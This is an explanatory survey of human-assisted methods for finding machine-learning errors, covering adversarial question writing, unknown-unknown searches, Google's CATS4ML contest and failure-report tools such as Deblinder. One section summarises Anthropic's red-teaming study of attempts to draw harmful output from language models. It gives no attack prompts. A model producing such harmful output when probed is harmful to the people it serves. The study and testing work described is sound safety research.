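The next generation of models can also make such a collection obsolete. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) gives the example of SWAG, a set of questions built with the help of models. Most systems did poorly on it when it came out, but BERT soon "solved" it. Adversarial NLI lasted somewhat longer. GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger model of 2020, scored barely above chance on it when given only a few examples. Kiela and colleagues recommend having workers try to fool several different models at once, but admit that this guarantees nothing about future models.

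### Are they good examples to learn from?

Sentences written to fool a model may also differ from those it will process in use, which matters most if a firm wants to train on them. Earlier comparisons of adversarial and ordinary collections couldn't resolve this concern because the collections differed in other ways, including the texts and workers used.

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues ran a large experiment that randomly assigned workers to write questions either to fool a live model or in the usual way, without one. They then trained a variety of models on each set of questions and tested them on many other question sets. The models trained on adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial questions, but worse on a diverse collection of tests from outside the training domain.

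Because the assignment was random, differences between the workers are unlikely to explain the result. The most likely explanation is that people trying to fool a model favor certain kinds of question, and a model trained on those gets too little practice on the rest. Adding ordinary questions to the adversarial ones may avoid the problem. Kiela and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which training only on adversarial questions hurt performance on ordinary ones, while training on both preserved or slightly improved it.

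The result is a serious objection to using these errors as the main training data, but they can still be useful for diagnosis. A firm can use unusual sentences to find out whether its model misreads negation.

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) argues that one or a few rounds may be too short a trial, and considers what would happen if data collection continued for years. Adversarial NLI offers some support for this, since its first two rounds evidently did not cover the weaknesses that workers found in the third. After training on those two rounds, BERT scored only 33% on the third, no better than guessing, even though workers had written that round's examples to fool RoBERTa rather than BERT.

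Collecting data for years would have been too expensive, so the experiment used many small rounds on a limited set of texts. Workers wrote statements under three conditions: with no model, with a fixed model, and with a repeatedly updated model. In the twentieth round against the updated model, one worker wrote "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts", which a reader can presumably check only by counting relatives.

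The design separates the effect of writing against a model from the effect of writing against one that improves. If an unchanging model has a weakness, workers can exploit it in all twenty rounds, whereas an updated model may learn to handle it, so that workers have to find another. But the experiment tests the trained models on new statements about the same texts, so success would show only that many rounds can cover the ways of misreading those texts. To get the same benefit for language in general, researchers would have to collect statements about far more texts.

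### From wrong answers to harmful ones

All these projects relied on questions with a correct answer. But a chatbot writes free text, and its most worrying failures may be offensive or dangerous answers, whether or not they contain a mistake. Researchers call the deliberate search for such answers red teaming, after the military practice of having one group play the enemy.

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published 38,961 attempts by people to get harmful output from language models. The harms ranged from offensive language to subtler kinds of unethical but non-violent content. Like the rounds of Adversarial NLI, the attempts also served to compare models, in this case four types at three sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model):

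- a plain language model
- the same kind of model with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless
- a model that drafts several answers and returns the one that scores best for harmlessness
- a model trained on people's ratings of its answers to be helpful and harmless

Among the models trained on people's ratings, larger ones were harder to attack. Size made no clear difference for the other three types.

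Not all of the 38,961 attempts made the model fail, and deciding which ones did is harder than in earlier projects such as Adversarial NLI, where a checker could compare a statement with a text. Kiela and colleagues had foreseen this difficulty with models that write freely, and suggested asking a person whether an answer is good enough. For harmful output, the failure rate then depends on what the judges consider harmful. If one judge counts a crude joke as harmful and another counts only dangerous advice, they will find very different failure rates in the same conversations. Researchers are still working on how to make this judgement, which is the subject of *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026).

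## From single errors to patterns of error, 2020 to 2021

By 2020, researchers had several ways of collecting cases that a model gets wrong, but a firm can't tell from a list of failures which other cases will fail. Suppose a filter for hateful pages misses a page that disguises abuse as a recipe. The filter may miss all abuse disguised as recipes, or all abuse that contains no slurs, or only this one page. To repair the filter or send risky pages to a person, the firm has to find out which is true.

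### Naming the pattern

In *Towards Hybrid Human-AI Workflows for Unknown Unknown Detection*, Liu and colleagues (2020) split the search for unknown unknowns between people and a second classifier, a method they called Patterned Beat the Machine. According to Han and colleagues, people first look for patterns among the unknown unknowns, and these patterns are then used to train the second classifier, which searches for more errors.

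In the cats and dogs example, workers might notice that several of the dogs the model mistook for cats were white. The second classifier would then pick out white dogs from the photographs that the model confidently calls cats. Each white dog it finds is another example of the error.

How much work this saves depends on how well the second classifier recognises the pattern. The table uses an invented pool of 10,000 photographs, 200 of which show white dogs.

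| Second classifier | Photographs it flags | White dogs among them | Photographs to label per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random inspection) | – | – | 50 |
| Finds 80% of white dogs, wrongly flags 1% of the rest | 258 | 160 | 1.6 |
| Finds 80%, wrongly flags 5% | 650 | 160 | 4.1 |
| Finds 50%, wrongly flags 20% | 2,060 | 100 | 20.6 |

Because white dogs are rare in the pool, raising the false-alarm rate by a few percentage points multiplies the number of images people must label. Even the poor classifier in the last row cuts the labelling per error found by more than half, but it misses 100 white dogs.

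White dogs may well be a hard pattern for the second classifier to learn, since the first model failed to tell them from white cats. If workers supply only white dogs as examples, the second classifier may learn to recognise white animals and flag every white cat in the pool, so it needs examples of both. Other patterns are harder still, such as abuse written as a joke. Most people can recognise it, but a classifier may not, and then the pattern is useful to the filter's designers but doesn't help anyone find more cases.

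Naming a pattern also lets researchers test it directly on new photographs, which the 2011 experiments did not do. Suppose a model is wrong on about 5% of photographs overall. If it is wrong on 45 of 50 new photographs of white dogs, the pattern is real. If it is wrong on only three of them, the workers probably saw a pattern in a coincidence.

Han and colleagues object that people would struggle to define patterns in complex images. A photograph of a bird on a lake also contains water, reeds and perhaps a boat, and someone who sees the model's mistake can't easily tell which of these caused it.

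### Comparing captions with the model's view

Han and colleagues therefore ask people only to describe what is in a picture, and leave it to a program to work out where the model sees things differently. The process runs in rounds:

1. The model classifies about 1,000 photographs and gives each answer a confidence.
2. Five people describe each photograph in a sentence. A program extracts the nouns, merges synonyms and gives partial credit to broader terms, so that "pigeon" also counts towards "bird".
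3. For each photograph with a confidence of at least 0.65, the program lists the 100 most similar photographs twice. One list uses the image features on which the model relies, and the other uses the nouns.
4. The program selects the 100 photographs whose two lists have the least in common.
5. These join the training set, each labelled with the noun that people used most, and the model trains again.

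The aeroplane that the model misclassified as a bird probably resembles birds in flight in the model's features, but its captions resemble those of other aeroplanes, so the two lists differ. For a zebra that the model classifies correctly, both lists should contain mainly zebras.

The program compares the first item in each list, then the top two, then the top three and so on, giving more weight to the top places. If one list begins A, B, C and the other A, D, B, they share the first item, one of the top two and two of the top three. The score runs from 0 for completely different lists to 1 for identical ones.

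The experiment recruited no workers. It used photographs from COCO, a public collection, with captions that five Mechanical Turk workers had already written for each picture. Han and colleagues chose pictures of six kinds of object but trained the first model only on birds, zebras and trains. The other three kinds, giraffes, aeroplanes and clocks, made up about half of the test photographs, and the model was bound to get all of those wrong.

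They tried two versions. One added only photographs of the three missing kinds to the training set, which assumes the firm already has a good idea of what is missing. The other added photographs of any of the six kinds.

| | At the start | Missing kinds only, round 5 | Any kind, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs added so far | 0 | about 400 | about 900 |
| Overall accuracy | 46% | 83% | 82% |
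| Errors on the missing kinds | 529 of 1,037 | 130 of 989 | 134 of 967 |

Further rounds brought little improvement. About 100 training photographs of each missing kind were enough for good results, and using more than 200 hardly helped further. Errors on the original three kinds gradually rose from 29 to between 50 and 60 by the last round.

Retraining also made the model less confident in its remaining errors. At the start, its average confidence was 0.785 when it was wrong about a missing kind and 0.678 when it was wrong about a kind it had learned. Two rounds later, its confidence in errors on the missing kinds had fallen significantly. Many unknown unknowns had become known unknowns, which a firm can catch with uncertainty sampling. This seems the most useful result of the experiment, because the model can become less confident in its errors on giraffes before it learns to recognize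 them well.

It is less clear whether comparing the lists caused the improvement. In the first round, 55 of the 100 selected photographs showed a missing kind of object, but 51% of the test photographs did, so 100 random picks would have included about 51. The confidence threshold probably removes more of the missing kinds than of the others, which would make the fair benchmark somewhat lower. Adding random photographs might therefore have improved the model almost as much, but Han and colleagues don't report that comparison. Their method found more errors than Lakkaraju's bandit or Bansal and Weld's coverage method. However, with up to about 500 added photographs, the coverage method produced the better model because its selections were spread more evenly over the missing kinds.

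These comparisons count only the photographs selected, but the new method needs 5,000 captions, covering all 1,000 photographs in the test set, before it can select the first 100. The bandit and the coverage method need only one label for each photograph they pick. Once the captions exist, a program could compare the most frequent noun in each photograph's captions with the model's answer, which would reveal most of the errors without any lists. Han and colleagues argue that a thorough search should examine every confident prediction because some errors may be scattered, but a firm that accepts this would have to label everything.

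### When the labellers make mistakes

Most closed-pool experiments had assumed a labeller who is always right. Dong, Zhang and Demartini (2020), in *A Region Selection Model to Identify Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, tested their search method without that assumption. The method uses a second network, already trained on a large general collection of photographs. The program clusters the pool by this network's features and selects photographs whose cluster doesn't match the original model's label. People label those, the second network trains on their labels, and the program then selects photographs on which the two models disagree. This repeats until the labelling budget runs out. Like query-by-committee, the method misses any mistake that both models make.

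The test used the cat and dog photographs, with no black cats in the training set. Simulated labellers mislabelled between 5% and 30% of the photographs. At 30%, the search still found about 320 errors, compared with fewer than 200 for the coverage method.

Dong and colleagues also tried giving each photograph to several labellers within the same budget, so they could check only a third as many photographs. All the methods found fewer errors this way. The new search did poorly with fewer than 100 queries because the second network had too few correct examples to learn from.

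They report how many errors each search found but not how many false alarms it raised, and repeated labels help mainly by reducing false alarms. Suppose a firm can afford 300 labels, the model is wrong about 20% of the photographs, and the labellers' mistakes are independent. With three labels per photograph, the majority decides.

| Labellers' error rate | Labels per photograph | Photographs checked | Real errors found | False alarms |
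|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 300 | 57 | 12 |
| 5% | 3 | 100 | 20 | 1 |
| 30% | 1 | 300 | 42 | 72 |
| 30% | 3 | 100 | 16 | 17 |

Single labels reveal more real errors in both cases, but at an error rate of 30%, most of the apparent errors they reveal are false. A firm could label every photograph once and then recheck only the apparent errors.

The search also got worse at finding the most confident errors. Its accuracy was 81% at a confidence threshold of 0.65 and 85% at 0.75, but it fell to 68% at 0.85 and 40% at 0.95. (Dong and colleagues nevertheless describe the method as performing better at higher thresholds.)

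In these simulations every photograph is equally likely to confuse a labeller. Dong and colleagues mention that difficulty could vary between photographs and leave this for later work. This variation matters because a majority vote corrects random slips but doesn't resolve photographs that people in general disagree about.

### Google's contest for misread photographs

Google collected a large set of such cases, partly by accident, in a contest called Crowdsourcing Adverse Test Sets for Machine Learning (CATS4ML). It ran until April 30, 2021 and was open to researchers and developers anywhere. Participants searched for photographs that image classifiers mislabelled, using 1.3 million images the organisers had selected from Open Images, a public collection of about 9 million. Most of the labels in Open Images are machine-generated, and people have checked only a small share of them.

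*CATS4ML* (Paritosh, Wong and colleagues, 2021), a set of slides introducing the contest, uses muffins as an example. A participant searches for "muffin" in the collection's online viewer, looks for images of other things among the results and submits a file that pairs each of these images with the label. Paid raters then judge whether the label applies, and the pair scores if their judgement differs from the average answer of several models. A cupcake that the models call a muffin would therefore score if the raters reject the label.

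Aroyo and Paritosh say participants had to choose from 24 labels, though a later analysis lists 23. The labels include objects such as canoes and chopsticks, events such as funerals, and occupations such as nurse and firefighter. One image could score under two labels. For example, a bagel that the models misclassified as a doughnut would count once as a false "doughnut" and once as a missed "bagel".

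*Is a picture of a bird a bird?* (Parrish, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports that only ten people entered. They submitted more than 14,000 pairs, and 10,668 remained after invalid and duplicate ones were removed, an average of more than 1,000 per participant. The collection may therefore reflect the search habits of a few people as much as the weaknesses of the models. Birds account for 26% of it, and Parrish and colleagues suggest this is because bird pictures were plentiful and easy to browse.

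Nineteen professional raters checked each pair, seven in the United States, seven in India and five in Canada. For 8,326 pairs on which the raters disagreed among themselves or with a model, another 14 raters saw a machine's answer and decided whether it was right. Parrish and colleagues call a pair clear if at least 66% of the raters gave the same answer, yes or no.

| Outcome | Pairs | Share of all 10,668 |
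|---|---|---|
| No clear answer from people | 4,104 | 38% |
| Clear answer, all six models right | 1,784 | 17% |
| Clear answer, at least one model wrong | 4,780 | 45% |
| Clear answer, all six models wrong (included in the row above) | 710 | 7% |

These six models may not have been the ones that decided the contest scores. All six were Google variants of a single design, so a different kind of model might be right about an image that they all got wrong. Parrish and colleagues count any disagreement with people as a model error, without a confidence threshold, so some of the 4,780 verified errors may be known unknowns.

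### Sorting the errors by cause

*Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* (Paritosh, 2021) identified a set of failure modes in the contest's 13,000 submissions and turned the results into a test set for rare failures. Parrish and colleagues later had two experts examine about 2,000 of the pairs and propose seven types of error, plus "other". The 14 raters then chose among these types whenever they thought the machine was wrong. The table lists the three most common types. A type is counted for a pair if at least a quarter of the raters chose it, so a pair can appear in more than one row.

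| Type of error | One model wrong | Two models wrong | All six wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object looks like something else | 4% | 15% | 55% |
| Unusual depiction of the object | 1% | 59% | 33% |
| Misleading background | 1% | 41% | 30% |

Raters rarely named a cause when only one model was wrong, probably because the answer they saw was usually right. The more models got an image wrong, the more often raters attributed the error to resemblance, such as when a model labels a bat as a bird. This makes sense if models with the same design and similar training can't distinguish the two shapes, whereas an odd background may cause errors in only some of them.

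The balance between false alarms and misses also varied by label. When people agreed about a "muffin" submission, 96% of the time they said the picture didn't show a muffin, so nearly all the possible errors were false alarms. When they agreed about a "smile" submission, 93% of the time they said there was a smile, which a model could only get wrong by missing it. Some of this difference could have come from how participants searched, since scanning search results for muffins turns up false muffins but not muffins that were missed.

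Types as broad as "looks like something else" explain an error after the fact, but a firm can't use them to predict which pictures a model will get wrong. A narrower hypothesis, such as "bats look like birds to this model," would allow this, and the firm could test it on new pictures of bats. The contest supplies plenty of material for such hypotheses but no error rates, because participants chose the pictures for being misleading.

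The projects differ in how they divide the work between people and machines:

| Project | Who finds errors | Who generalises from them | Who verifies them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned Beat the Machine | People, then a second classifier | People name a pattern and the classifier applies it | A person has to label whatever the classifier flags |
| Dong and colleagues | A program, from disagreement between two models | The second model, by training on the labels | Simulated labellers |
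| Han and colleagues | A program, from captions and image features | The model itself, by retraining | The people who wrote the captions |
| CATS4ML | Ten contest participants | Researchers, who sort errors by cause | Paid raters in three countries |

### Errors on which people disagree

The organisers had asked for pictures that people can interpret reliably, but the raters reached no clear answer on 38% of the submissions. Anyone who looks for pictures that confuse a model will tend to find strange ones, which also confuse people.

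The scoring may have encouraged this. The contest data came with five human ratings per pair. Suppose the majority decides and 60% of people would call a certain drawing a bird. Five random raters will still reject that label 32% of the time. If the models label these drawings "bird", a participant who submits 100 of them can expect about 32 points without finding a single clear mistake.

The raters disagreed because particular pictures and labels were difficult, not because they made random mistakes of the kind that Dong and colleagues simulated. If every rater had made a mistake on 10% of pictures at random, at least 13 of the 19 would have agreed on all but about two pictures in 1,000. The first group of raters failed to reach that level of agreement on about a third of the pictures.

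| Label | Submissions | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coach | 215 | 87% |
| Thanksgiving | 94 | 83% |
| Bird | 2,781 | 52% |
| Smile | 1,035 | 25% |
| Muffin | 539 | 17% |
| Chopsticks | 877 | 8% |

Some of these pictures don't contain the answer. A roast turkey on a table may or may not be a Thanksgiving dinner, and a person in a white coat may be a physician or a chemist. For 2,039 pairs, raters most often answered "unsure." Adding raters can't resolve such cases, but knowing when or where the photograph was taken might.

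With birds, the problem is usually what the label means. People agree that a picture shows a painting of a bird, a team mascot or a roast chicken, but disagree on whether that counts as a bird. For one drawing, 67% of the American raters accepted the label "bird", 60% of the Canadians rejected it and all the Indian raters were unsure. There were only five Canadian ratings, so this example shows little about Canadians. Agreement across the whole collection was only moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

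A clearer question would help with the birds, because the same model answer may be an error for one product and correct for another. An app that identifies wildlife should not count a painted robin as a bird, but someone searching for pictures to put on a greeting card would probably want it included. A firm that decides in advance whether such pictures count can settle many disputed cases with a sentence in the instructions.

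The wording of the question also mattered. Of the pairs that both groups of raters judged, 36% changed category between "Is the label in the image?" and "Is the machine correct?". Nearly all of these moved into or out of the unclear category, and only 15 switched between a clear yes and a clear no. Some changes were likely anyway, because the second group included different people and the researchers had deliberately passed on many borderline pairs. But knowing the machine's answer may also have swayed the raters. For one picture, 74% of the first group said it didn't show a canoe. When the second group learned that the machine had answered "canoe", 71% of them said the machine was right. In a statistical analysis, the type of question explained more of the variation in raters' answers than either the label or the country. People who verify claimed errors should therefore probably judge each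 case before seeing the model's answer.

Like the work of Attenberg and colleagues, the formula for an unknown unknown assumes a single correct answer. A drawing that half of all people call a bird has no such answer. A model that labels it "bird" with a confidence of 0.98 is overconfident, and so is one that labels it "not a bird" with the same confidence. Comparing the model's score with the share of people who accept the label would reveal the problem in both cases, but this takes many ratings per picture. The standard error of the estimated share is about 11 percentage points with 19 raters and 22 with five.

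## People explain how image and language models fail, from 2017

A designer who has found a group of pictures that a system gets wrong still has to work out what to repair. This is especially hard when several programs work in sequence, because any of them may have caused the mistake. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, paid crowdworkers to correct each program's output by hand and measured how much the final result improved. (The conference version dates from 2017.)

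Their test case was a system that wrote captions for photographs, partly to describe them to people with visual impairments. It had three parts:

1. A detector listed words that fitted the photograph, each with a score, from a vocabulary of 1,000.
2. A language model turned these words into 500 likely sentences without access to the photograph.
3. A reranker compared the sentences with the photograph and picked one.

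One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the image. The detector had listed "blender", though with a low score of 0.57. The language model had built an implausible sentence around the word, and the reranker had chosen that sentence, so all three parts contributed to the error.

Correcting one part of a captioning system can make the caption worse. In one case, the detector wrongly listed "computer" for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. Removing that word made the caption less accurate, because the language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses and produced a sentence about a person instead.

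### Repairing one part at a time

The experiment used 1,000 photographs from COCO and workers on Mechanical Turk. Workers corrected the detector's output by adding missing words and removing wrong ones. For the language model, they flagged sentences that were badly written or described something unlikely. They did not see the photograph for this task, because the language model had no access to it either. For the reranker, they picked up to three of its ten best captions.

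After each repair, the remaining parts ran again and workers rated the new captions from 1 to 5. A caption counted as satisfactory if most workers rated it 4 or 5.

| Part repaired | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected improving the detector to help more than improving the reranker. The full run cost $1,850, of which $900 went on the language model. Repairing the language model alone raised the share of satisfactory captions by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance in a sample of this size.

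Correcting only the objects in the detector's list gave 69.1%, while correcting only the activities gave 57.1%, slightly worse than no repair. The language model often turned the corrected activities into nonsensical phrases such as "A woman holding an office".

These repairs simulate a perfect component, so they show the most a designer could gain by improving it, but not how hard that would be. The reranker also had an advantage in this test because workers chose the captions they liked, and similar workers then rated them.

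### A tree of failure conditions

Simulated repairs help to locate a fault in the system, but a designer also needs to know which photographs set it off. Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018), in *Towards Accountable AI*, reused the same photographs and corrections to answer this with a method called Pandora:

1. Describe each photograph by a list of words, either the workers' corrected list or the detector's own.
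2. Group photographs with similar lists. In the experiment this gave 30 groups.
3. In each group, fit a decision tree that predicts whether people will find the caption satisfactory.

The tree can use the words or signs of how well each part is working, such as the detector's confidence. Each path through the tree is a readable condition, like the decision rules in Contradict the Machine, except that these conditions predict failure. In kitchen photographs, for example, captions often failed when someone was standing. People preferred captions that named a more specific activity, such as cooking. In photographs that the detector associated with baseball, most captions were wrong if the detector had also listed "kite".

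The word "cat" was a useful warning sign. The detector listed it for 20% of photographs, but only 3.8% contained a cat, so at least 81% of these listings were false.

With the workers' word lists, separate trees for each group of photographs correctly predicted whether a caption was satisfactory 75.6% of the time, compared with 59.7% for a single tree covering all the photographs. Always predicting a satisfactory caption would have been right 57.8% of the time, so the single tree improved on that by only 1.9 percentage points. The separate trees should also be compared with making the same prediction for every caption in a group, because some groups are easy to predict without a tree.

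| Group | Accuracy of always predicting "satisfactory" | Accuracy of the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetables | 100% | 100% |
| Trains | 77% | 78% |
| Waterfront | 60% | 67% |
| Baseball | 80% | 90% |
| Kitchens | 59% | 77% |
| Snowboarding | 75% | 95% |

The tree adds nothing for vegetables or trains but a great deal for snowboarding. These figures are rough because each group has only 33 photographs on average.

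Trees built from the detector's own word lists were slightly more accurate overall, at 78.6%. So the system's internal signals were enough to predict failures once people had judged which captions were satisfactory. The workers' lists were more useful for explaining failures to someone outside the project, because they described things anyone can recognise in a photograph, such as someone standing in a kitchen, rather than signs of a fault inside the system, such as the detector listing a kite.

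### Asking people why a model failed

Pandora's conditions can only use features in the word lists or the system's signals. If nobody recorded that a person's glasses had thin frames, no tree can use that detail. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, therefore asked people to explain errors in their own sentences. They had also tried short tags, but found that these missed actions and complex details.

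These failure reports were modelled on the bug reports people send to software makers. A bug report often includes a record of the code that failed, and a single report may be enough to find the fault. A failure report consists of a picture and one person's opinion of it, so a developer needs many to see a pattern.

The first model they studied detected whether a person in a headshot was wearing eyeglasses, as a passport-control kiosk might need to do. It was a neural network trained on CelebA, a public collection of more than 160,000 pictures of celebrities, and it was over 99% accurate. Because the model had only two possible answers, it was obvious what each mistake was, so workers explained why they thought it had happened. One worker, for example, blamed rimless, reflective glasses.

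The second model wrote captions for pictures of animals. A caption can be wrong in many ways, so here workers described how it was wrong. A worker might report that a dog was holding a frisbee although the caption mentioned a tennis ball.

Each worker on Mechanical Turk received $1 for explaining three pictures, which took five minutes on average, or $12 an hour. The study collected 163 "why" reports on the eyeglass detector and 55 "how" reports on the captioner, which at that rate cost about $73 before the platform's fees. Only workers who had completed more than 500 tasks with an approval rate above 98% could take part.

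The researchers already had labels for the pictures and showed workers only those the model had got wrong, so the workers didn't have to find errors themselves. This removed the temptation to invent errors, which had been a major problem in Beat the Machine. But nobody had a set of correct explanations to check the workers' answers against, so workers earned the same amount whether they guessed carelessly or carefully.

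### Deblinder and its ten testers

A developer can read 163 sentences, but a popular product might attract thousands. Cabrera and colleagues built a program, Deblinder, to help developers find patterns in these reports. It extracts key phrases and places those with related meanings close together on a map, so "frames" appears near "rims" and "helmet" near "hat". Deblinder represents each phrase by 300 numbers that reflect how people use its words, then reduces these to two dimensions, keeping similar phrases close where possible. Phrases that occur in more reports appear in larger type.

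Clicking on a phrase brings up the reports and pictures behind it. The developer can then collect those that support a suspicion, name it and test it. On the captioner's map, "frisbee" stood out. The model described many standing dogs as holding a frisbee, whether or not there was one in the picture. It also tended to describe standing animals as running.

Ten practitioners tried Deblinder on the eyeglass reports in sessions of up to an hour. Eight were doctoral students and two were software developers.

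| Suspected cause of errors | Practitioners who named it |
|---|---|
| Thin, clear or missing rims | 7 |
| Dark or tinted lenses | 5 |
| Covered eyes | 4 |
| Poor image quality | 2 |
| Person looking sideways | 2 |
| Eyebrows mistaken for frames | 1 |
| Shadow over the eyes | 1 |
| Glasses in an odd position | 1 |

One practitioner was so impressed by the reports that they said "there's no way this is Turker data". But all ten practitioners worked from the same 163 reports, so their agreement suggests that Deblinder brings out common themes but is only weak evidence that the themes are true.

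Three practitioners weren't sure how specific a hypothesis should be. "Face is obstructed" covers many pictures, while "hair is covering their face" is easier to act on but might leave out faces covered by hats or hands. One practitioner solved this by starting with a general hypothesis and narrowing it if the tests didn't support it.

Another practitioner, whose product chained several models together, pointed out that Deblinder couldn't show which model was at fault. The simulated repairs in the captioning experiment were designed for that problem. The interviews also suggested that failure reports suit only tasks the reporters understand. Most people can explain why a system missed a pedestrian, but few could explain an error on financial data, and explaining errors on X-rays would take radiologists.

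Two practitioners at first misunderstood the reports. One thought other developers had written them as hypotheses. The other didn't realise that the model had got all the pictures wrong. This second misunderstanding is easy to make and has serious consequences.

### Why a report is not a cause

Suppose 40% of the reports on missed glasses mention clear frames. Whether this is evidence that clear frames confuse the model depends on how many people wear them. If 40% of all the people wearing glasses have clear frames, the model misses clear frames at the same rate as other frames.

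The general rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. The share of pictures that both have the feature and lead to an error can be written in two ways:

P(error | feature) × P(feature) = P(feature | error) × P(error)

Dividing both sides by P(feature) and by P(error) gives

P(error | feature) / P(error) = P(feature | error) / P(feature).

The left side is the model's error rate on pictures with the feature divided by its overall error rate. For a systematic failure, this ratio must be clearly above 1. Failure reports can help estimate P(feature | error) but not P(feature), because nobody writes reports on pictures the model got right.

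If the model misses 100 of 10,000 people wearing glasses, its error rate for that group is 1%. In the table, each error leads to one report.

| Feature | Share of reports | Share of all wearers | Ratio | Error rate with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear frames, if common | 40% | 40% | 1 | 1% |
| Clear frames, if less common | 40% | 10% | 4 | 4% |
| Shadow over the eyes | 5% | 0.5% | 10 | 10% |

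The shadow has by far the highest error rate but appears in only five reports. Deblinder would print "clear frames" in larger type even if the frames were unrelated to the errors.

The share of reports that mention a feature can also differ from the share of errors that have it. If workers mention clear frames in only half of the pictures that show them, then a feature mentioned in 40% of reports is present in 80% of errors. To account for this, a developer could have workers describe a mixture of correctly and incorrectly classified pictures without telling them which is which. Workers would then leave out clear frames at the same rate in both sets, and the developer could compare how often they mentioned them in each.

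Even a ratio well above 1 doesn't prove that the feature causes the errors. Cabrera and colleagues give the example of clear glasses that all sit low on the face. Suppose the model misses 10% of glasses worn low and 1% of glasses worn normally, whether or not the frames are clear, and that clear glasses are worn low much more often than others.

| Frames | People | Glasses worn low | Missed | Error rate |
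|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1,000 | 800 | 82 | 8.2% |
| Dark | 1,000 | 100 | 19 | 1.9% |

The model's error rate is four times as high for clear frames, even though the frames don't cause the errors. This is called confounding. A firm that responded by collecting more pictures of clear frames in the normal position would waste its money.

### Two ways to test an explanation

Deblinder offers a check for each problem. A developer can test whether the model does worse on clear frames by searching the photo site Flickr for more pictures of them, running the model and marking each answer right or wrong, while Deblinder keeps a running percentage. This estimates P(error | feature) directly, because the new pictures include ones that the model gets right.

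A handful of pictures won't be enough if errors are rare. If the true error rate for clear frames is 4%, there is a 44% chance of seeing no errors in 20 pictures, and about a 2% chance in 100. Because Flickr pictures differ from passport pictures, the developer should compare the error rate for clear frames on Flickr with the rate for other glasses on Flickr, not with the model's original error rate.

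More pictures don't remove the confounding, however, since people in them may also wear their clear glasses low. The developer can instead edit a picture to darken the frames and leave everything else unchanged. If the model then detects the glasses, the pale frames contributed to the error.

They may not have been the only cause. Darker frames might also help the model detect glasses it had missed because of their position, so it makes sense to try moving the glasses too. Editing the picture can also leave traces that affect the answer. Success with one picture is little evidence of how common the problem is, which is a reason to use both checks.

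### Did the explanations help to improve the model?

Cabrera and colleagues also tested whether the practitioners' hypotheses were useful for retraining the eyeglass detector. They searched Google Images for pictures of the suspected problems, removed those that didn't fit and compared three sets of training data:

- a random part of CelebA, with 600 further CelebA pictures
- the same part with 644 general pictures of people with and without glasses
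- the same part with 673 targeted pictures, showing people with clear glasses or covered faces

The targeted pictures included 312 people without glasses, presumably so that the model wouldn't learn to associate every covered face with glasses.

The model trained with the targeted pictures had the highest F1 score at almost every training set size. Adding the general pictures also gave better results than training on CelebA alone, so part of the benefit came simply from using pictures from a new source. The benefit shrank as the training set grew, probably because about 650 pictures make little difference to a set of 40,000 to 70,000.

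The fair comparison, between the targeted and the general pictures, suggests that the hypotheses identified real gaps in the training data. But the experiment combined several hypotheses and measured performance over the whole test set, so it doesn't show which of them were right. It also didn't test pictures chosen by developers who hadn't read any reports, and a developer might well have guessed that clear frames are hard to detect.

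### What a model should use and what it does use

A worker who writes a failure report has to imagine how the model reached its answer. *What Should You Know?*, a paper on scene recognition with concepts, gives workers some evidence of how it did. Its method, Scalpel-HS, uses a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influenced the answer.

In one example, a model confidently classified a kitchen as a conference room. One group of workers says what identifies the room. They check a program's list of objects and relations in the picture, rate the relevance of each from 1 to 20, add anything missing and mark the essential ones. The kitchen was recognisable by its microwave, oven, counter and sink. Other workers draw boxes around the highlighted areas and name what is there, here a chair and the ceiling.

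Comparing the two lists gives a short description of the error. The model may have missed something relevant, such as the oven, or relied on something misleading, such as a sofa in a conference room that led it to answer "living room".

To save labour, a program divides the pictures into groups and gives workers only the most central picture from each. If the model is confidently wrong about that picture, Scalpel-HS flags the others in the group on which the model is also confident. Like Patterned Beat the Machine, it uses a few human judgements to find many similar errors. Each of the two tasks used 300 workers, who were recruited through Prolific and paid $1.15 each, or about $690 in all.

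The researchers planted many of the errors in the test. For example, they removed beds from the training pictures of every kind of room except bedrooms, so that the model would tend to call any room with a bed a bedroom. They tested two neural networks on two collections of indoor scenes and compared Scalpel-HS with Lakkaraju's bandit.

| Misleading objects, ResNet network, Places collection | Share of flagged pictures that were errors | Share of errors flagged |
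|---|---|---|
| Lakkaraju's bandit | 63% | 38% |
| Scalpel-HS | 86% | 52% |

Scalpel-HS had the higher F1 score in all eight comparisons, by 3% to 64% (31% on average). In one comparison, however, the bandit found more of the errors (63% against 53%).

Involving people helped with this less than one might expect. With 300 annotated pictures, it improved precision by 26% and recall by 10% over a version with no human input. Asking people what the model should use accounted for only about 5% of each. That question matters more for the explanation, because without it a designer would learn that the model had relied on a chair but not that it had overlooked an oven.

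The planted errors all concerned people or objects, which workers can easily name. Errors caused by lighting or an unusual angle might be much harder to explain this way. A saliency map is also less specific than the word a worker attaches to it. If the map highlights a chair, the model could be responding to the chair's shape, its colour or the edge it makes against the wall. Editing the picture would help show which.

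Crowdworkers also gave plausible explanations for some errors that nobody had planted. For instance, the model classified hospital rooms as bathrooms when it relied on a sink and a counter.

### The same comparison for text

If a model errs because it relies on the wrong clues, comparing its clues with those people use should make its errors predictable. *XCrowd* (Smirnova, Yang and Cudre-Mauroux, 2024) tested this on models that extract relations from sentences. Given "The twins, Fred and George, are Percy's younger brothers", such a model should recognise that Fred and Percy are siblings.

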